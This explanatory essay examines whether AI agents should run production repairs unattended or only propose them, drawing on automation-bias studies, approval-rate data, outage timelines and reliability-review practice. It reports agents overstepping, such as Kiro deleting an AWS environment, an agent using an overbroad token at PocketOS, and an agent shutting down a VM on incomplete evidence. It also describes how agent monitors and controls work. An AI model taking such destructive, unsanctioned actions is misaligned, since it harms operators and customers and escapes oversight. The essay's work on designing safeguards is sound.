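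The same documents link an AI tool, Amazon's Q, to an incident on 2 March that caused 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon hasn't confirmed that this is the wiki case, but it probably is, since the company admits to only one incident involving AI. A second outage, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million lost orders, about fifty times as many, after somebody deployed a production change without formal approval.

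Amazon's explanation is compatible with the advice having played a role. The engineer acted on a false statement, and the surrounding systems then let one person's mistake spread. Correcting the wiki would prevent this mistake, but limiting how far a change can spread would also help with mistakes that don't involve AI.

### The S3 outage of 2017

Amazon had an earlier and much larger example of the second problem, with no AI involved. On 28 February 2017, engineers were investigating why the billing system for S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, was running slowly. An authorised engineer, following an established playbook, ran a command to remove a small number of servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that one input was wrong, so the command removed many more servers than intended.

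Those servers supported two other parts of S3, one that tracked where every stored object was and one that allocated space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests in the region during the restart. It took longer than expected because S3 had grown a great deal and AWS had not fully restarted either part in its larger regions for many years. The command ran at 9:37 a.m., customers could read files again by 12:26 p.m., and S3 was back to normal at 1:54 p.m. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the dashboard's administration console depended on S3.

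An agent might have prevented this slip by producing the full command for the engineer to paste. But somebody still has to choose the number of servers, and an agent can get that wrong too. A number that is too high is hard to spot in a well-formed command, because the reviewer has to know how many servers each part of the service needs.

AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a part of the service below its minimum capacity. AWS also began auditing its other operational tools for similar safety checks and brought forward work to divide S3 into smaller units that recover faster.

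### Why people follow a wrong recommendation

Psychologists have studied this kind of error for decades, often with flight simulators. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), covers two related problems. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears mainly when people are doing other work at the same time. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. People who do this miss problems the aid didn't flag and follow its wrong recommendations.

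In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiment on complacency, volunteers kept a simulated aircraft on course and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system missed some faults, and the volunteers were supposed to catch them. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33% of the missed faults. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82%. They caught nearly all of them when watching the gauges was their only task.

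An on-call engineer is closer to the first group. She has colleagues to update and dashboards to watch, and her agent has probably been right in most recent incidents. If the agent improves from 90% to 99% correct, it makes fewer mistakes, but she may catch a smaller share of them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested automation bias by having students fly a simulated aircraft with or without a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions. The students knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

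Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. They also discuss people who look at the right reading without taking it in. Telling engineers to review the agent's commands carefully therefore does little to ensure that they will.

What the automation does for the person also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked the automation in each by how much of the work it took over. With more automation, people did better while it worked, but when it failed they did worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an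 action.

An agent that reports "this slot has been inactive for nine days" is analysing information, while one that writes the command to drop the slot is choosing an action. By this measure, a ready-to-paste command is already past the point where people start to cope badly with failures, even though propose-only is often described as the cautious arrangement. It might help if the agent showed its findings first and wrote the command only after the engineer had said what she thinks is wrong. But this would give up some of the speed that makes the agent useful, and it would be irritating during a routine repair.

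These experiments are only a rough guide to how engineers work with coding agents. In many of them, the automation failed by stopping and the person had to take over, which is a different task from noticing that a command is wrong. Some of the simulated tasks also required a quick response, while an engineer can spend minutes checking a command if the outage allows it.

### What approval rates can and can't show

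Under its default settings, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users for permission before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, though it says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

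That qualification matters a great deal. As with the low refusal rate of OpenAI's reviewing agent, the figure could reflect good proposals or lenient review. If users never reject a good proposal, all of these combinations produce the same figure:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Share of wrong proposals that people catch | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% |
| 5% | 60% | 97% |
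| 30% | 10% | 97% |

The reviewer in the first row is perfect, and the one in the third is nearly useless. The second row represents the careful engineer from the earlier loss model, who catches six of the ten wrong steps among 200. Users also reject harmless commands, for instance when they change their minds, so the 3% of commands refused can't all be counted as errors caught.

To measure how well people check commands, researchers need some that they already know are bad. The developer website Hyrax reports such a test in an article on the August change. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which replaces most of the prompts in auto mode, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

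A reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong steps would miss between eight and nine of the ten in the loss model. But an engineer responsible for a live database has more reason to look closely than a tester does. She also sees far fewer prompts if the agent asks only about state-changing commands. Anthropic also used the comparison to justify replacing manual review, so an independent test would be valuable.

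The classifier's score may not apply to runbooks either. A command that deletes a home directory looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, but in the full-disk example, a single command can be the right repair or a serious mistake, depending on whether `orders_replica_2` is coming back. A classifier without that information can't distinguish the two cases. A block rate alone also doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier stopped.

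People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Someone who has just corrected a plan could also reasonably approve most of the commands that follow from it.

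Experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that users move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

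This is a sensible way to supervise someone writing code, because a developer can discard a bad edit. It is much less suitable for production, where a single request can delete a database before anyone can interrupt. Engineers who pick up the habit while writing code may keep it when they are on call.

### What the engineer needs to see

In the full-disk example, a bare proposal might read: "An inactive replication slot is filling the disk. Run `select pg_drop_replication_slot('orders_replica_2');`" The diagnosis is correct, and the command may be too. But the engineer has nothing to compare the command with, so her approval would mostly reflect how much she trusts the agent.

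An adequate proposal would contain the same command with enough information to test it. The figures here are invented, for a disk of 1,000 gigabytes:

| Part of the proposal | Content |
|---|---|
| Command | `select pg_drop_replication_slot('orders_replica_2');` |
| Target | The production orders primary, `orders-db-1`; this one slot and no other |
| Evidence | Raw output from 03:06: 950 GB in use; slot inactive for nine days and holding back 410 GB of log |
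| Source | Step 4 of the full-disk runbook, last edited in May 2026 |
| Still unknown | Whether the replica's server is gone for good; the agent found no ticket about it |
| Predicted effect | Disk use falls to about 54% within minutes of the next checkpoint; if it doesn't, stop and delete nothing by hand |
| Way back | None once the primary has removed the old log; a returning replica would need a rebuild of several hours |
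| Time left | About 26 hours at the average rate of the past nine days |

The evidence should be the raw output, not the agent's summary. The engineer can also run the slot-listing query herself in a few seconds. If `orders_replica_2` doesn't appear in the results, she is probably connected to the wrong server.

Showing the engineer the command's source and the date of that source addresses the problem in Amazon's wiki case. If she sees that the runbook was last edited in 2019, she has a reason to look up the command in the current manual before she runs it.

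Predicting what a command will do is useful because the result can contradict the prediction. A dry run can supply the prediction for some commands, but PostgreSQL has no dry run for dropping a replication slot, so the agent has to calculate the effect from the size of the log. The prediction also has to include the delay until the next checkpoint, or the engineer may conclude too soon that the repair has failed and start deleting files from `pg_wal`.

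The most important entry is probably the one about what the agent doesn't know. An engineer can click "Approve" without supplying the missing fact. The tool could instead require her to type what happened to the replica's server before it displays the command. She could still type nonsense, but she would at least have read the question. PostgreSQL will refuse to drop the slot if the replica has reconnected and is using it, but this doesn't help if the server is still offline and due back in the afternoon.

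The proposal is also much longer than the bare one, and an engineer who received eight rows for every command would soon stop reading them. But only the repair step needs a proposal like this, so she has just one to read during the incident. The last row shows that she has an estimated 26 hours to read it. The log could grow faster once customers wake up, but she probably has enough time to set another alert at 97%, go back to bed and ask the replica's owner in the morning.

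## What does waiting for a person cost during an outage?

The engineer in the full-disk example could go back to bed because she had about 26 hours before the disk filled. Suppose nobody followed up in the morning, and the disk filled before dawn the next day while she was asleep. PostgreSQL would shut down, and customers couldn't pay. An agent could find the fault within minutes, but if it could only propose commands, the shop would stay closed until she woke up and ran them.

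### The case for letting the agent act

Reliability targets leave little time for a person to respond. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. An engineer who needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in has used about a third of that time before running a command.

The automation chapter of Google's SRE book describes a case where people were too slow. In 2008, Google engineers wanted to move the database behind the company's advertising products onto a shared pool of machines, where programs often had to change machines once or twice a week. Each time a primary database moved, another copy had to take over, which took people 30 to 90 minutes. To stay within the error budget, it had to take less than 30 seconds. The engineers wrote a program, Decider, that met this limit 95% of the time. Google sees no sense in making a person press a button called "Allow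 system to continue to run" for well-defined jobs like this. But Decider was a fixed program with one job, so its success doesn't show that a language model can be trusted with a wider range of repairs.

Microsoft argues that frequent approvals take up too much of engineers' attention. If every meaningful action needs approval, it writes, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time", and the agent has changed only the interface. Approving only the agent's overall plan isn't a solution either, because everything after that approval runs unchecked. Microsoft would keep human review only for irreversible actions with serious consequences, though for now it requires approval for every production change.

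Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services. One five-minute approval per incident would take 125,000 hours in total, but only about 42 hours per service, or roughly one working week. Some teams might gladly spend that time to get a second opinion.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google project that AI coding tools will quadruple the pace of software development, and they argue that operating costs can stay level only if agents change production themselves. If each software change is as likely to cause an incident as before, an engineer who now gets two alerts a night will get eight. They also expect code reviewers to start rubber-stamping code as the volume grows. People approving repairs would probably do the same, so waiting for approval would add more delay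 overall and catch fewer errors.

But the fourfold increase is a projection, and better testing could keep incidents from rising as fast as the number of changes. The argument also applies to agents that wait for approval before acting, so it is more direct support for giving agents credentials than for removing the person.

### Where the minutes go

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose cloud incidents and suggest repairs, uses a common division of an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Mitigation can be split further into deciding on a repair, executing it and verifying the result, and approval adds time mainly to the decision.

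Outage measurements also start at different points. According to O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, Microsoft's Azure engineers count time to mitigate from when customers are first affected, and divide it into time to detect, time to engage the right engineer and time to fix. Walia, also at Microsoft, starts counting at detection, which gives a shorter time for the same outage.

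The table below works through the outage at the shop, counting from when customers can't pay. The minutes are invented, although five minutes for detection would fit an alert like the one in a Microsoft demonstration, which checks every minute over a five-minute window. The repair is to delete a reserve file like GitLab's, which frees 50 GB, and restart the database.

| Stage | At the keyboard, no agent | At the keyboard, agent proposes | Asleep, no agent | Asleep, agent proposes | Agent acts alone |
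|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting for the engineer | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | 20 | 3 | 20 | 0 (done during the wait) | 3 |
| Decision | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Execution | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Verification | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 37 | 23 | 52 | 35 | 18 |

The decision takes longer with an agent because the engineer has to read evidence she didn't gather. Customers may be able to pay again before verification ends, but nobody knows until someone has checked.

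The agent's diagnosis saves 14 minutes if the on-call engineer is at the keyboard and 17 if she is asleep. Letting the agent act alone saves another 5 minutes if she is at the keyboard and another 17 if she is asleep. Approve-then-execute would take about as long as propose-only, because most of the delay comes from waiting for her and very little from her typing.

The time saved also depends on the agent's speed. If its diagnosis took 15 minutes instead of three, she would be at her desk by the time it finished, and waiting for her would add only the five minutes she spends reading. A company can get the same result by spreading its on-call engineers across time zones, so that whoever gets the alert is awake.

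Slow detection can add more time than any of these delays. At Azure, detection took ten times as long when customers noticed an outage before the monitoring caught it. At the shop, that would add 45 minutes, whether the agent or a person runs the repair.

### What companies have measured

The most reliable figure is probably from Google, where a diagnostic system reduced the mean time to mitigate incidents by 10%, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. When someone declares an incident, the system searches monitoring data, logs, playbooks and similar past incidents. It then gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and suggests how to check it. The 10% comes from an A/B test, which compared incidents with and without this help.

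The paper reports a larger reduction, roughly 44%, from dashboards that an AI system assembles for each incident. More than a hundred specialised troubleshooting programs run checks in parallel to supply these dashboards. The 44% applies only to "supported incidents", and the paper doesn't say it comes from an A/B test. Supported incidents may have been easier to begin with, which could account for part of the difference.

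Both figures come from help with diagnosis, before any agent executes a repair, though engineers can also start some repairs from the dashboards, which may contribute a little to the 44%. A company whose agent can read production but not change it could therefore hope for most of these gains. Both figures are Google's own, and the paper gives no comparable figure for AI Operator, which repairs minor incidents unattended and has run on thousands of incidents.

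The A/B test is important because comparing averages from before and after a change is a poor way to judge whether the change helped. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to show that mean time to mitigate and similar statistics are poorly suited to judging improvements. Although the simulated improvement always worked, the average time to repair appeared to get worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of runs for three companies, according to figures Blameless quotes from the study. Most companies have far fewer incidents than Google, so their average could easily rise after they buy a useful agent or fall after they buy a useless one.

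Microsoft's figures show a larger improvement but are harder to interpret. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that the Azure App Service team cut its time to mitigate from an average of 40.5 hours, with people alone, to three minutes. This 810-fold difference suggests that the two figures cover different kinds of incident, or that the 40.5 hours include time when nobody was working on the problem. An engineer quoted in the same post praises the agent's help with quota requests, which are routine work rather than outages.

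AbdulAziz also says that the agent "handled autonomously" more than 35,000 incidents in nine months, though Microsoft says in another announcement only that they were "mitigated". By August 2026, Microsoft claimed that the agent resolved "up to 50%" of its 1.5 million incidents without human intervention. This is hard to reconcile with the company's rule that a person must approve every production change. Perhaps many of these incidents were false alarms or cleared up by themselves, so they needed no change, or perhaps some teams don't follow the rule. If no change was needed, the agent saved engineers work but didn't shorten any outages.

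Amazon's figures again mostly measure diagnosis. In March 2026, AWS said that customers testing its DevOps Agent, which couldn't yet change production, reported up to 75% lower time to resolution. One of them, Western Governors University, resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours after the agent traced the cause to a faulty configuration.

Audible, another customer, told AWS that the biggest gains came in overnight and high-severity incidents. This fits the case of the sleeping engineer in the table, though here too the agent saved time by finding the cause faster. Audible also put the agent's accuracy at 84%, so about one answer in six was wrong. A wrong diagnosis may waste a few minutes of an engineer's time, but it could make the outage worse if the agent acts on it.

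Bilal and colleagues describe two studies in which agents executed their own commands, one with 150 Linux administration tasks in a sandbox and one with repair playbooks for microservice faults. They conclude that neither study supports broad unattended operation in production. The studies also don't compare an agent that executes repairs with one that proposes the same repairs to a person, so they provide no measured times to compare with the 5 and 17 minutes in the table.

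### Who takes over when the agent can't repair the fault?

If agents do the routine repairs, engineers get less practice at them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues accept this and call attempts to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills" counterproductive. They want engineers to design the limits on agents and check the data used to evaluate the agents, while people still handle novel incidents.

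Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, warned about this division of work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and can make the hard parts harder. Skills fade without use, and people can recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. But operators have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

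She also needs to know the current state of the system. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer who gets an alert after an agent has failed doesn't have that time. AI Operator posts its whole investigation when it hands over an incident, which should help. But a long account of a wrong theory could mislead her.

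Suppose a company has 20 incidents a month at night, and an agent repairs 18 of them alone, saving 17 minutes each, or 306 minutes in total. If lack of practice makes each of the other two last just over two and a half hours longer, the company has saved no time overall. Google's position depends on the extra delay being well below that, but its paper gives no evidence about this. Bainbridge's evidence comes from control rooms and cockpits, where some of the skills were physical, so it doesn't settle the question for software either.

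Google's book cites Bainbridge's paper and agrees that people lose both their fluency and an accurate picture of the system when automation takes over. It recommends regular drills, but it also says that many of Google's systems can no longer do without automation. Bainbridge didn't oppose automation either. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the most investment in training. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator.

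Having the agent only propose commands does little to preserve engineers' skills. Bainbridge observed that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in "being 'intelligent'", and that if they merely carry out its instructions, a machine could do that more reliably. An engineer who pastes in the agent's command isn't practising diagnosis. To keep her skills, she would have to diagnose some incidents without the agent, and those incidents would last longer.

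### When delay is expensive

In the earlier loss example, a check that caught 60% of wrong steps saved an average of 18 minutes of outage per step, and one that caught 10% saved three. Waking the engineer adds 17 minutes, so it is barely worth it even if she catches 60%. If she is already at the keyboard, the check takes five minutes, which is clearly worth it if she catches 60% but not if she catches only 10%.

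The shop's outage is easier to handle than these averages suggest, because the irreversible step, dropping the slot for `orders_replica_2`, can wait. Deleting the reserve file frees 50 GB, and restarting the database then lets customers pay again. At the rate the log has been growing, that space will last about 26 hours, so the engineer can investigate the replica in the morning, before anyone drops its slot.

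A pause is most useful before a step like that, where the evidence may be misleading. Google's book describes a storage cluster in which engineers had left the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, an automated program took an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and wiped the whole cluster. Google had other live copies of the data. A replication slot marked inactive could mislead an agent in the same way.

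A single wait matters little in a long incident. At Microsoft, incidents that had a troubleshooting guide took about 13 hours to mitigate on average, and a 17-minute wait is about 2% of that. Delay also does little harm while a healthy replica is serving customers or a disk is filling slowly.

When an outage has to end very quickly, an agent may be too slow as well. A 99.99% availability target allows about four minutes of outage a month, and the agent in the table needs 18 minutes even when it acts alone. Failures that have to end within seconds need a fixed mechanism like Decider. Bainbridge made the same point about nuclear reactors.

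Waiting therefore does the most harm in outages that would last between a few minutes and about an hour, when customers are already affected, no script covers the fault and nobody is awake. It is worse if the damage grows with time, as when a slow payment service makes the checkout page send more and more retries.

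## What do reliability reviews ask about access to production?

An agent that acts alone could save the online shop 17 minutes of outage at night. At a company like Google or Amazon, a team that wanted to give the agent a credential to do this would probably have to pass a reliability review, in which engineers check whether a system can fail safely and whether they could recover it. Reviewers distrusted broad access to production long before agents existed, because people and ordinary scripts had done a lot of damage with it.

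### Before launch and after an incident

Engineers review a system before launch. Google calls this a production readiness review, and AWS calls it an operational readiness review (ORR). After an incident, engineers write a postmortem that explains what happened, why, and what they will change. Amazon calls its version a "correction of error".

Google's reviews can start at the design stage. According to O'Reilly's *Design Tradeoffs*, the template for Google's design documents has sections on reliability and security, which remind teams to start a readiness or security review if they need one. Design reviews sometimes take place several quarters before engineers start the work. Early review would help with agents too, because a team can choose a narrow tool more easily before it relies on a broad one.

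AWS analyses every significant event, even if customers didn't notice it, and turns the lessons into questions for later readiness reviews, according to its *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022). By that standard, an agent's wrong command deserves an analysis even if someone caught it in time.

AWS's *OPS07-BP02 Ensure a consistent review of operational readiness* recommends asking people from security, operations and development for at least one requirement each, keeping the first list of requirements to about thirty items, and trying it on a single system.

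AWS's *Example ORR questions* includes risk ratings for some answers. AWS asks whether someone other than the author reviews and approves every code change to production, including changes to infrastructure and operational tools. A team that answers no is rated "High Risk", even if it has never had an outage. AWS suggests adding a manual approval step and limiting permissions to a set of approvers. Teams also have to describe how each component could fail, what they have done to reduce the blast radius (the most that a single failure could damage), and whether they have practised restarting the service.

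Even a thorough review can miss problems. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out what depended on it. They had reviewed the plan thoroughly, but within minutes users inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers couldn't undo the change because they had never tried the rollback in a test environment. They restored access within an hour by another method, and Google now requires teams to test the rollback before running tests on that scale.

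### The automation that wiped too many machines

*Emergency Response*, a chapter in Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016), contains a good example of a small request with a very large effect.

During a routine test, engineers submitted two requests in a row to shut down the same small server installation. On the second request, the automation looked up the machines in the rack and got an empty list. It passed that list as a filter to the machine database, which treated the empty filter as "all machines". The automation then queued every machine in all the small installations worldwide for disk wiping.

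The on-call engineers switched off the team's automation and moved traffic to larger installations, which Google managed differently. Users could get responses throughout, though some were slow. Reinstalling most of the machines took three days.

Google engineers Perot and Schulman describe what is apparently the same event in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (2018), though they put the cleanup at two days. In their version, an engineer had tried to send one rack to be wiped. They argue that safeguarding the automation is easier than fixing everything that uses it.

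The automation needed permission to wipe machines to do its job, but the permission that let it wipe one rack also let it wipe all of them. Google's analysis identifies the root cause as missing sanity checks on the automation's commands, rather than the duplicate request. An agent with permission to drop `orders_replica_2` would pose a similar risk if the same permission let it drop every slot.

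Google had been reducing its engineers' own access for other reasons. Its early automation relied on SSH, a way of logging in to remote machines, and people needed root, or unrestricted administrator rights, on many machines to run most commands. After a security mandate, Google cut these rights to the minimum that each job required. Small administration programs took over the work and logged each operation's requester, parameters and result. Engineers who could install software on a machine now needed separate permission to read the logs there.

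### Zero Touch Production

Google later made this approach a general rule, which *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) calls Zero Touch Prod. The rule allows a change to production only if automation makes it, software validates it beforehand, or a person makes it through an audited "breakglass" mechanism. Breakglass access lets an engineer bypass the usual controls in an emergency but leaves a record for others to check.

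Google's current security documentation describes this as a goal and lists automation, safe proxies and audited emergency access as the permitted routes. A safe proxy is a program that checks and logs an engineer's request before passing it to the server.

The rule was written for people. In *Zero Touch Prod*, their talk on the rule, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) blame many outages on typing errors, tests accidentally run against production and mistakes in configuration files. They also mention malicious insiders. The slides (USENIX, 2019) include an example of an engineer who "just" wants to reboot some servers and delete old data. She writes a quick script that nobody reviews. A wildcard mistake makes it run on every machine and delete other data as well, and nothing slows it down or records who did it. An agent deleting old files from `pg_wal` through a shell would be working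 in much the same way.

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of all the outages it evaluated. That is a large share for one rule, though the estimate is Google's own. The proxies cost money to maintain and can fail, and engineers may resist them.

The proxies don't necessarily limit how much a command can do. One sample policy in the book lets an administrator run Google's cluster management tool with any parameters, as long as a lead approves. The lead may notice a command that would stop too many programs, but the policy itself wouldn't block it.

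Emergency access exists partly because an outage can also take down the normal tools. *Emergency Response* describes a configuration change that made programs across Google crash repeatedly, including many that staff relied on. Some on-call engineers moved to secure rooms with backup access to production. Google's alternative access methods worked, but the company concluded that engineers needed to know them better and test them more often.

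An agent that repairs outages would have a reason to ask for emergency access in almost every incident. If it got that access each time, emergency access would become routine, and people would probably stop reading the audit records. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to have separate identities, partly so that agents never perform actions reserved for humans. They don't mention emergency access, but it seems an obvious one to reserve.

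### Google's four requirements for agents

Papapanagiotou and colleagues set four requirements for any agent that works with Google's production systems. Each would have made a difference in a case described earlier.

| Requirement | What it means | A case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent has no standing, human-like credentials and gets only the access it needs, when it needs it | PocketOS, where a forgotten token worked for the whole hosting account |
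| Rate limits and circuit breakers | Software slows the agent down or cuts it off, and people can interrupt any action | Tests in which agents kept changing things after a wrong diagnosis |
| Mandatory dry runs | Every system that agents use can report what a command would do without doing it | DataTalks.Club, where a dry run would have listed the production database |
| Safe tools | No tool can take down production by itself, whoever calls it | The S3 outage of 2017, where a wrong number removed too many servers |

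The requirement for safe tools is the hardest to meet. To drain a cell (move traffic away from a group of machines), an agent at Google has to use a control system that checks whether the remaining machines have enough capacity. It can't run a script instead. An ordinary shell fails this requirement, and so does a PostgreSQL session with superuser rights. PostgreSQL also has no dry run for dropping a replication slot, so on a strict reading, an agent at Google couldn't use that command until somebody built a safer version.

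An agent also has to do well in tests before it can act without approval. Google compares its answers with "Golden" data, which are past incidents where human experts have confirmed the correct repair. If the repair was to roll back a release, the agent's answer counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require a sustained and statistically significant success rate, but they don't say how high it must be.

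### Microsoft's five questions

Microsoft drew up its review questions after four failures of its own agent, including the virtual machine that the agent shut down after three of five safety checks. In plainer words, they are:

| Question | Safe answer |
|---|---|
| Can the agent read, change or get around the software that controls its tools, identity, rules and credentials? | No |
| Can it achieve the same effect through another tool or route that avoids the control? | No |
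| How can sensitive data reach the agent or leave the system? | A complete list, with a control on each route |
| For each important action, can the platform show who asked, what the agent did and touched, what data and evidence it used, and whose authority it had? | Yes |
| If evidence is missing, old or unclear, does the agent reliably stop acting on its own? | Yes |

Microsoft writes that if the answer to any of these questions was "no", it wasn't running a guarded agent. That can't be quite what Microsoft means, because "no" is the right answer to both questions about getting around controls.

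The question about missing evidence adds to Google's list, because the agent in the virtual machine case acted on incomplete evidence and could still have met all four of Google's requirements. It had the authority it needed, it acted on one machine, and a dry run would have correctly reported that the machine was about to shut down.

### What government agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to "anticipate what could go wrong" and assess how it might affect their operations. When CISA (2026), the American cyber-security agency, announced the guidance, it named as risks "accountability gaps" and "privilege escalation", in which an agent ends up with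 more access than anyone intended. TechInformed reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lists privilege first among five risk areas.

The guidance also recommends considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, such as eliminating low-value processes, which "may be lower risk compared to agentic AI solutions". For the shop, that could mean setting `max_slot_wal_keep_size` so that a dead replica can't fill the disk, although a replica that stays disconnected too long may then need a rebuild.

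In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre followed with its own advice, urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

The most detailed recommendations came on 16 October, when the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for what they call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The agencies recommend least-privilege access, giving an agent only the rights its task requires. They want organisations to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

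The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and the work should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. Because the leaders approve the deployment as a whole, a company could follow this recommendation and still let the agent run individual commands unattended. The agencies also recommend ways to block or stop an agent quickly. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though they can also apply to companies that deploy them.

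More guidance is on the way. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* mentions a February concept paper from a NIST centre on identity and authorisation for agents. It also quotes David Soto, head of security at Trellix, who calls the US government's efforts so far "barely starting". "Least privilege" is good advice, but reviewers still have to work out which commands a particular runbook needs.

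### Why unbounded access is a finding in itself

Reviewers look at what a credential permits as well as how its owner intends to use it. They find the worst command it allows, then ask what that command would destroy and how the team would recover. A reviewer who tested the PocketOS token the day before the deletion could have reported that it gave far too much access.

The risk of a command also depends on when it runs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that draining a cell may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when regional traffic peaks. The reviewer therefore has to consider how much damage the most harmful permitted command could do if it ran at the worst time.

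The agent's 200 repairs without a disaster don't show that direct access saves time overall. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test results, the team can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 1.5%. If a disaster means a day's outage, a 1.5% rate would mean an average of almost 22 minutes of outage per repair, more than the 17 minutes the agent saves by not waiting for an engineer. The true rate may be far lower, but 200 repairs are too few to establish that.

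A better objection is that the same reasoning would also rule out the on-call engineer's own login. Google accepts that conclusion, which is why Zero Touch Prod applies to people. A small company can't build all of Google's tools, and its reviewers may reasonably accept the risk for three engineers they know. They would still need to make a separate decision about an agent, which works faster and may read text written by outsiders.

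The same reasoning can support giving an agent direct access. If the worst it can do is restart one of ten web servers, reviewers might let it act without approval even if it is often wrong.

### Was it "user error, not AI error"?

After Kiro reportedly deleted an AWS environment in December 2025, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. A spokesperson told The Stack that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

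Reviewers can test each suspected cause by asking whether the outage would have happened without it. Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment with a narrower role, and even with the same role, the environment would have survived if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. On the reported facts, the outage required both the broad role and Kiro's choice to delete the environment.

A postmortem could list the causes separately, because each calls for a different fix:

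| What to explain | Possible fix |
|---|---|
| Why the role could delete the environment | A narrower role |
| Why nobody stopped the deletion before it ran | Review by a second person |
| Why the agent chose deletion over a smaller repair | Different instructions or tools, followed by tests on similar faults |
| Why the interruption lasted 13 hours | Practice at rebuilding the environment |

Amazon's mandatory peer review for production access addresses the second row, though The Stack notes that AWS didn't say who counts as a peer. AWS had already rated the lack of a second reviewer as "High Risk" in its sample questions. Those questions are about code changes, so they may not have covered what Kiro did. But a readiness review is meant to catch foreseeable problems, and GeekWire reports that a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

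Reviewers who look only at an agent's permissions may miss a problem in how it tends to act. An agent that tends to delete and rebuild will do the same with whatever a narrower role still lets it delete. In Microsoft's virtual machine case, the agent's permissions were correct, so a review of access alone would have found no cause. Blaming only the agent would be just as bad, because the next tool or person could still misuse the broad role.

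The October practices allow for both kinds of cause. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards, and they include the example of an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. PocketOS fits this definition well. Kiro is harder to classify, since engineers had let it make changes and no account mentions a rule against deletion. If an attacker's text had told the agent to delete something, investigators would classify the incident differently because the action would count as instructed.

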